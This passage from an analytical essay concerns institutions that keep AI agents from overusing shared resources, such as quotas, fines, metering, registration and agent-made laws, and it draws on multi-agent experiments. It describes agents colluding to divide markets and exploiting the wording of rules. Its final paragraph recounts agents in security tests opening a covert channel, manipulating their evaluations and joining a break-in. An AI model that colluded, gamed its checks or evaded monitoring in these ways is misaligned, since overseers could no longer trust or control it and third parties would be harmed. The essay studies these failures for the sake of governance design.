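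Huang and colleagues also used simple two-player games to estimate how much weight each model gives to others without any instruction. Converted to w, the weight was at least 0.8 for GPT-4o. Among the four newer models, it was zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and about 0.1 for GPT-5.4, which was not clearly above zero. If this carries over to shared resources, users can't assume that an ordinary assistant will hold back for their neighbours.

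The argument doesn't solve the switching problem. Huang and colleagues accept that one selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse while earning more than the others. They suggest that agents inspect one another's code for the prosocial objective before working together, which would make their restraint conditional again.

### Who sets the weight, and for whom

A farmer who cares about her neighbours can tell her agent to leave them some water. The agent is then both loyal to her and restrained. The question of legitimacy arises when someone other than the farmer decides how much weight her agent gives to the neighbours' interests.

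The provider is best placed to build in a weight on others' interests, but it knows little about any particular shared resource, such as a canal. It may also have interests of its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A weight on others could weaken such a commitment if the others include businesses that pay the provider. A booking agent that appeared to pass over a popular restaurant to spare its staff might really be steering customers to one that pays commission, and the user would have trouble telling the difference.

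The people who share a resource know more about it than providers do, and they have to live with the result. Farmers on a canal could vote on a limit and publish it in a form every agent can read. Providers would then need to supply a default only where nobody has set a limit. This would fit Ostrom's finding that shared resources tend to last longer when users help make the rules.

Somebody also has to decide whose welfare counts. The formula includes only current users of the resource, so even with a weight of 1 it leaves out future users, as bargaining does. It may also leave out people without agents. Huang and colleagues note that maximising total welfare can be unfair, but this problem doesn't arise in their experiments because the outcome with the highest total welfare is also fair to each player.

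Users should know about the restraint before they choose an agent. Otherwise, a farmer who asks for an hour of water and receives forty minutes will believe she got all there was. The drawback of telling her is that she also learns what she could gain by switching agents. But she would probably find out anyway by comparing her fields with a neighbour's, and would then have less reason to trust the agent about anything else. The agent could state in its daily report that it had left twenty minutes of water for the farms downstream, and what that water was worth to her. She could object if she thought it too much, and the farms downstream could check the twenty minutes against the meter.

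## Agents bound by outside rules

A canal committee can protect the reservoir without changing the farmer's agent. If the gate closes after forty minutes a night, an agent loyal only to her will try to make the best use of those forty minutes, and switching to a greedier agent won't keep the gate open longer. The committee still needs to know who is drawing water and how much, to penalize anyone who bypasses the gate, and to have a way to correct its own mistakes.

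### One person, one share

Agents are easy to copy or replace, so Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, wants to hold the person or organisation running the agent accountable and to keep records of what the agent did and which model it ran on.

False registrations can harm both the resource and the other users. In the last section's example, the best total effort for the five users is 0.5 in units of A/b, so each may use 0.1 and gets a benefit of 0.05 a period. If one of them registers three times and uses three shares, total effort rises to 0.7. That user then gets 0.09 and the other four get 0.03 each, the same result as when one user ignores the limit.

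The committee could instead fix the total at 0.5 and divide it equally among all registrations. Registering three times then doesn't harm the resource, but the cheat holds three of the seven shares and gets 0.107, while each of the others gets 0.036. A fixed total is enough to protect a fish stock, but the committee also has to check who is registering to protect the honest users' shares.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each agent a lasting digital identifier and signed credentials, which regulators could revoke if the agent broke the rules. To stop one person from collecting many identifiers, an institution could ask for proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human controls the agent. BrightID does this through a network of people who vouch for one another, and Worldcoin turns an iris scan into a code. An eye scan seems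 excessive for booking a tennis court, and many shared resources already have a simpler way to identify users. A canal committee knows which farms lie along the canal, and a clinic has its patients' records.

Lasting identities also matter for reputation, which is a weak substitute for enforcement among current agents. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran with changing partners, agents who saw a partner's history cooperated less when they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, so an agent with a bad record would do better to return under a new name. Agents cooperated less even with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

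### What the meter counts

A limit works only if it applies to the resource that is running out. *Global Coherence* reports an experiment in which teams of three agents were given a programming task and a shared limit of 20 commands. One agent planned the work, one ran commands and one checked the result. The first attempt to enforce the limit made no difference because the software counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the commands the teams ran. The teams ran between 22 and 67 commands.

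The next version counted the commands themselves. The table shows how often teams went over the limit on the same task.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 5 of 5 |
| Agents can see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| System refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 for two of the agents | 0 of 5 |

Seeing the running total reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29. But none of the agents was responsible for the total, so each could find a good reason to run one more command. These agents also shared a goal. Agents loyal to different users would have less reason to stop, and a running total would show them how much they could still take before the others did.

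Teams made slightly more progress on the task when the system refused extra commands than when nothing stopped them, scoring 0.874 out of 1 against 0.860. With separate quotas they scored 0.960. The quotas may not account for all of that gain, because the teams with the shared limit also faced an additional check. There were also only five runs of each arrangement, all with one model. Still, a good reason to prefer quotas when users compete is that a shared limit can start a race, as it did among the halibut boats.

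Under the shared limit, every team used all 20 commands, and the system rejected between 1 and 32 more. People often leave part of an allowance unused, as the west coast groundfish crews did. If agents routinely use all of theirs, a committee that has relied on some of the allowance going unused will have to lower the quotas or risk overuse.

### How large a fine has to be

Where nobody can cut off access, the expected fine must at least equal the gain from cheating, as in the earlier example of stolen water.

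In the example with five users, a user who keeps to the quota earns 0.05 a period. A user who alone ignores it earns 0.09, a gain of 0.04. If each user has a one-in-ten chance of being inspected each period, the fine has to be at least 0.4, or eight periods' income for an honest user, to offset that gain.

| Chance of catching a breach | Smallest fine that deters it | Periods of honest income |
|---|---|---|
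| 1 in 100 | 4.00 | 80 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Certain | 0.04 | 0.8 |

An institution can move down this table if logging is cheap. A booking platform that logs every request can deter cheating with a fine smaller than one period's income. Small fines are easier to collect, and users are more likely to accept them. An institution that relied on occasional inspections might need to take a deposit from each user, because some users couldn't pay a fine of eight periods' income.

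The fine doesn't have to rise if cheating spreads. A second user who breaks the quota gains only 0.024, because the first has already lowered the return on effort, and later ones gain less. This would not hold for a fish stock close to collapse, where users who hold back may find no fish left to catch later.

Suspension is less reliable than a fine, because its effect depends on how much the user cares about the future. With one inspection in ten, a suspension has to last eight periods to deter a user who doesn't discount later income. For a user with a discount factor of 0.9, it has to last 21 periods, and below a factor of about 0.89 even a permanent ban isn't enough. The AI agents in the electricity experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues depleted the reserve much as users with factors of 0.90 to 0.92 would, which is only slightly above the level at which a permanent ban fails. If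 every breach is detected, a suspension of one period is enough for a user with a factor of 0.9.

Logs can be wrong too. Suppose a check wrongly accuses one honest user in fifty. If one user in ten is inspected each period, an honest user has a 1-in-500 chance of losing eight periods' income. With complete logging, the chance rises to 1 in 50, but the fine is less than one period's income. Honest users lose the same amount on average under both systems. Complete logging spreads the loss more evenly but produces ten times as many wrongful fines, so users need an easy way to appeal.

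All this assumes that the meter is on the resource and not in the agent, whose log misses whatever its user takes by hand.

### Warnings, fines and ways back

The group behind the electricity experiment also tested enforcement in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of AI agents ran competing firms that each sold the same two products. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each leaving one product mostly to the other. This is the reverse of overuse, since the firms harmed their customers by cooperating. But a regulator faces the same problem as a canal committee, because the agents profit from something that harms other people.

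In one version, the agents had no rules about collusion. In another, their prompts included a written ban. In the last, a simple program monitored the public sales figures and applied a published list of penalties. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200, and could finally suspend it from the market. Warnings expired, and firms that competed properly for two rounds earned credits that reduced their fines. The program could impose only the listed penalties, and it recorded each one in a log that nobody could alter.

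In 90 runs of each version, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. Enforcement reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. The written ban made no reliable difference overall, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more when it was in place.

Reading the penalties did not always stop the agents from breaking the rules. Across the 90 enforced runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Much of the improvement may therefore have come after firms had been penalized. That delay is tolerable in a market, where the next round starts afresh, but in a fishery the fish would already have been caught.

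Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion with mostly the same market statistics that triggered the penalties. A firm that kept those statistics low but found another way to raise prices would have appeared to stop colluding. They also chose the size of the fines after trial runs in the same market, so the fines might work less well in other markets.

Starting with a warning spares an honest user a fine for a mistake, but it also lets a calculating agent break the rules once without penalty. In the example with five users, the first breach gains 0.04 and brings no fine. The second brings a fine of 35% of income, or about 0.03, so it is still slightly profitable. The third brings a fine of 75% and is unprofitable. If the record never clears, a user can gain about one period's income once and then has to stop. If it clears after ten honest periods, the user can repeat the breaches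 and earn about 8% more than honest neighbours over the long run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such cycles among the loopholes that designers should look for. A committee could close this one by letting the penalties expire but keeping the record for longer.

### Appeals and new rules

Whoever judges breaches can be biased or mistaken. Törnberg recommends recording the reasons for each decision and letting someone independent overturn it, but warns that appealing to a body with the same biases achieves little. A penalty can also take away a user's clinic appointment in a second, while a person may need a week to decide that the penalty was wrong. It would make sense to impose small fines at once and delay long suspensions until the user has had a chance to object.

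Rules also have to change when the resource changes. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta lets agents write their own rules in GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation that extends GovSim's five-agent fishery. After each harvest, an agent can propose a law as a short computer program that sets catch limits, imposes fines, transfers money or removes a member. Software checks the proposal and shows the agents what it would do, and the proposal becomes law if a majority votes for it.

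Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings must leave for good, which Rehm counts as starvation. The table shows how often the fishery lasted all twelve rounds without starvation in 40 runs of each condition using eight models.

| Condition | Without lawmaking | With lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough fish on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
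| Too few fish for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement when fish were plentiful would be statistically significant on its own, but not after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). The evidence is therefore encouraging but inconclusive. Lawmaking made no clear difference when fish were scarce.

In the condition with too few fish, the lake eventually yields only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. The agents could see this and often proposed removing somebody, but they almost never agreed to it. Across all three conditions, 17% of proposals were laws that would immediately remove a named member, and fewer than 2% of these passed. Nearly half of all proposals were catch limits, and 35% of those passed.

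The voters had some reason to oppose the removal laws. Removing one agent from a healthy lake would have been enough, but 91 of the 118 removal laws that named someone when fish were scarcest would have removed two or more, often including the agent that proposed the law. Agents that would have had to leave voted for these laws 6% of the time, and those that could have stayed voted for them only 18% of the time.

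Rehm then had the agents vote repeatedly on one removal law, changing when it took effect. It passed 8% of the time when it would remove a named agent immediately and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing the agents the full program didn't close the gap, although most of them mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. Telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the removed agent would not survive cut it by only 10.

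A shared treasury made most of these votes unnecessary. When the group began with 100 units in reserve, 11 of the 40 runs with too few fish succeeded, compared with one without the reserve, and ten of the 11 kept all five members. The reserve was large enough to have saved far more runs, since a shortfall of seven units a round for twelve rounds is 84 units. But the agents still had to pass a law to pay the money out and stop overfishing. Giving the models more time to reason also produced 11 successes, but the group removed members in all of them.

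This suggests that people who share a canal should build up a reserve and agree on drought rules while water is plentiful and nobody knows who will lose. The danger is that an agent may vote for a harmless-looking rule that will later cut off its own user. When the ballot named the agent that a future removal would affect, support fell by 39 points among agents that saw their own name and by less than 6 points among the others. Users should therefore see what a proposed rule would do to them in a bad year before their agents vote on it, or cast the vote themselves. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues similarly argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should have a say in the values of such institutions for as long as they bear the consequences.

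Rehm's scarce fishery is harsher than most real ones. Sharing 28 units equally gives each of the five agents 5.6, which would eventually starve them all. The usual remedy of cutting everyone's share by a fifth therefore isn't available there, although most farmers can survive with a fifth less water.

### Auctions with equal budgets

Equal quotas waste some of the resource when people want different things. A retired tennis player may be happy with a Tuesday morning court that is useless to someone with a job. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each user the same amount of a special currency and letting their agents bid for shared resources. An agent that gives way on one request could receive credits to spend on another that matters more to its user.

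The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by whether anyone envied another person's share. Suppose two players each have 100 credits. One spends 80 on a Saturday court, and the other spends 10 on a Tuesday court and saves 90. The division passes the test if neither player would prefer the other's court and remaining credits.

Because everyone starts with the same budget, a high bid reflects how much someone wants a court rather than how rich they are. This answers one objection to ordinary bargaining between agents. It works only if rich users can't buy credits with money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that exchange between the two currencies would need regulation. They also acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need another way to take part.

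An auction divides whatever is for sale but does not stop a committee from selling more water than the reservoir can replace, so somebody still has to set the total. Tomašev and colleagues describe a design but do not report testing it, and it is unclear how well an agent could judge what a Saturday court booking is worth to its user.

### Agreements between organisations

How well a limit restrains agents depends largely on who can enforce it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, distinguishes three situations. In the first, a single organisation governs all the agents, as a laboratory does when it shares out its own computing budget. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as businesses do when they join an online marketplace. In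 the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them all.

The framework treats overuse as one of the failures that appear when several organisations are involved. Reid and colleagues don't expect voluntary restraint to survive competition, so they want members to agree on usage limits and test their agents together in simulation. The shared system would then enforce the limits through prices, quotas or rationing, with circuit breakers that slow or pause all use if the total gets too high.

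They recommend keeping the trigger for a circuit breaker secret so that agents can't stay just below it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead published every rule. It can make sense for one institution to publish some rules and keep others secret. Users need to know their quota to keep to it, and they need to know the penalties to be deterred by them, but they don't need to know when the next inspection will be or exactly how much total use will shut the system down. A secret trigger does make it harder for users who lose access to prove that the system acted too soon.

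The framework combines existing research and doesn't test these controls experimentally. It also covers organisations' agents and doesn't directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents. Farmers or tennis players would first need an association, a council or a platform that could make rules for all of them.

### Owners, borders and loopholes

For many everyday resources, the obvious rule-maker is the company that owns the booking system, because it can easily identify users, count requests and block them. But the company may also sell its own personal agent and be tempted to show that agent open tables a second before anyone else's. A permanent log would help users check that the company had applied its published rules, but it would omit any requests the company never recorded, and the rules themselves could still be unfair.

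Törnberg recommends separating functions that create conflicting incentives. On a booking platform, the users or a public body could set the total use allowed and each user's share, the company could measure use, and an outside panel could hear appeals. Even then, a platform with no competitors could threaten to withdraw the service, and only a regulator could do much about that.

Borders cause a different problem. Suppose three of the five users live where the quota applies and two live across a river where it doesn't. If those two each take the amount that is best for themselves, the result is the same as when two of the five users switch to loyal agents. The group still does better than with no quota, but the three who obey the quota would be better off without it.

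Enforcing the limit at the point of access solves this problem for some resources. A clinic can apply the same rule to every booking, wherever the patient's agent is running. But when a river flows through two countries, each controls access only on its own side, and a migrating fish stock has no fixed point of access, so the governments have to agree on a total and on who will check it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that outside agents entering a local market should have to register and accept monitoring. That would work for a market, which can turn an agent away, but a registration rule alone would not stop an unregistered pump from taking water from a river.

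Agents may also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If a canal operator charges for gate openings longer than an hour, an agent can open the gate for 59 minutes several times a night. If a computing service limits the number of commands, an agent can combine fifty operations into one command. Measuring litres or processor time closes these loopholes, and a committee that reads its logs can usually find the next loophole. The committee can also forbid arrangements made only to get round a limit, but a person would have to judge those cases, which would be slow.

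Measuring what agents take is much more reliable than monitoring what they say to one another. Törnberg recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised attempts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Farmers' agents might also find a private channel, but any water that passed through a farm's meter would still count against its share.
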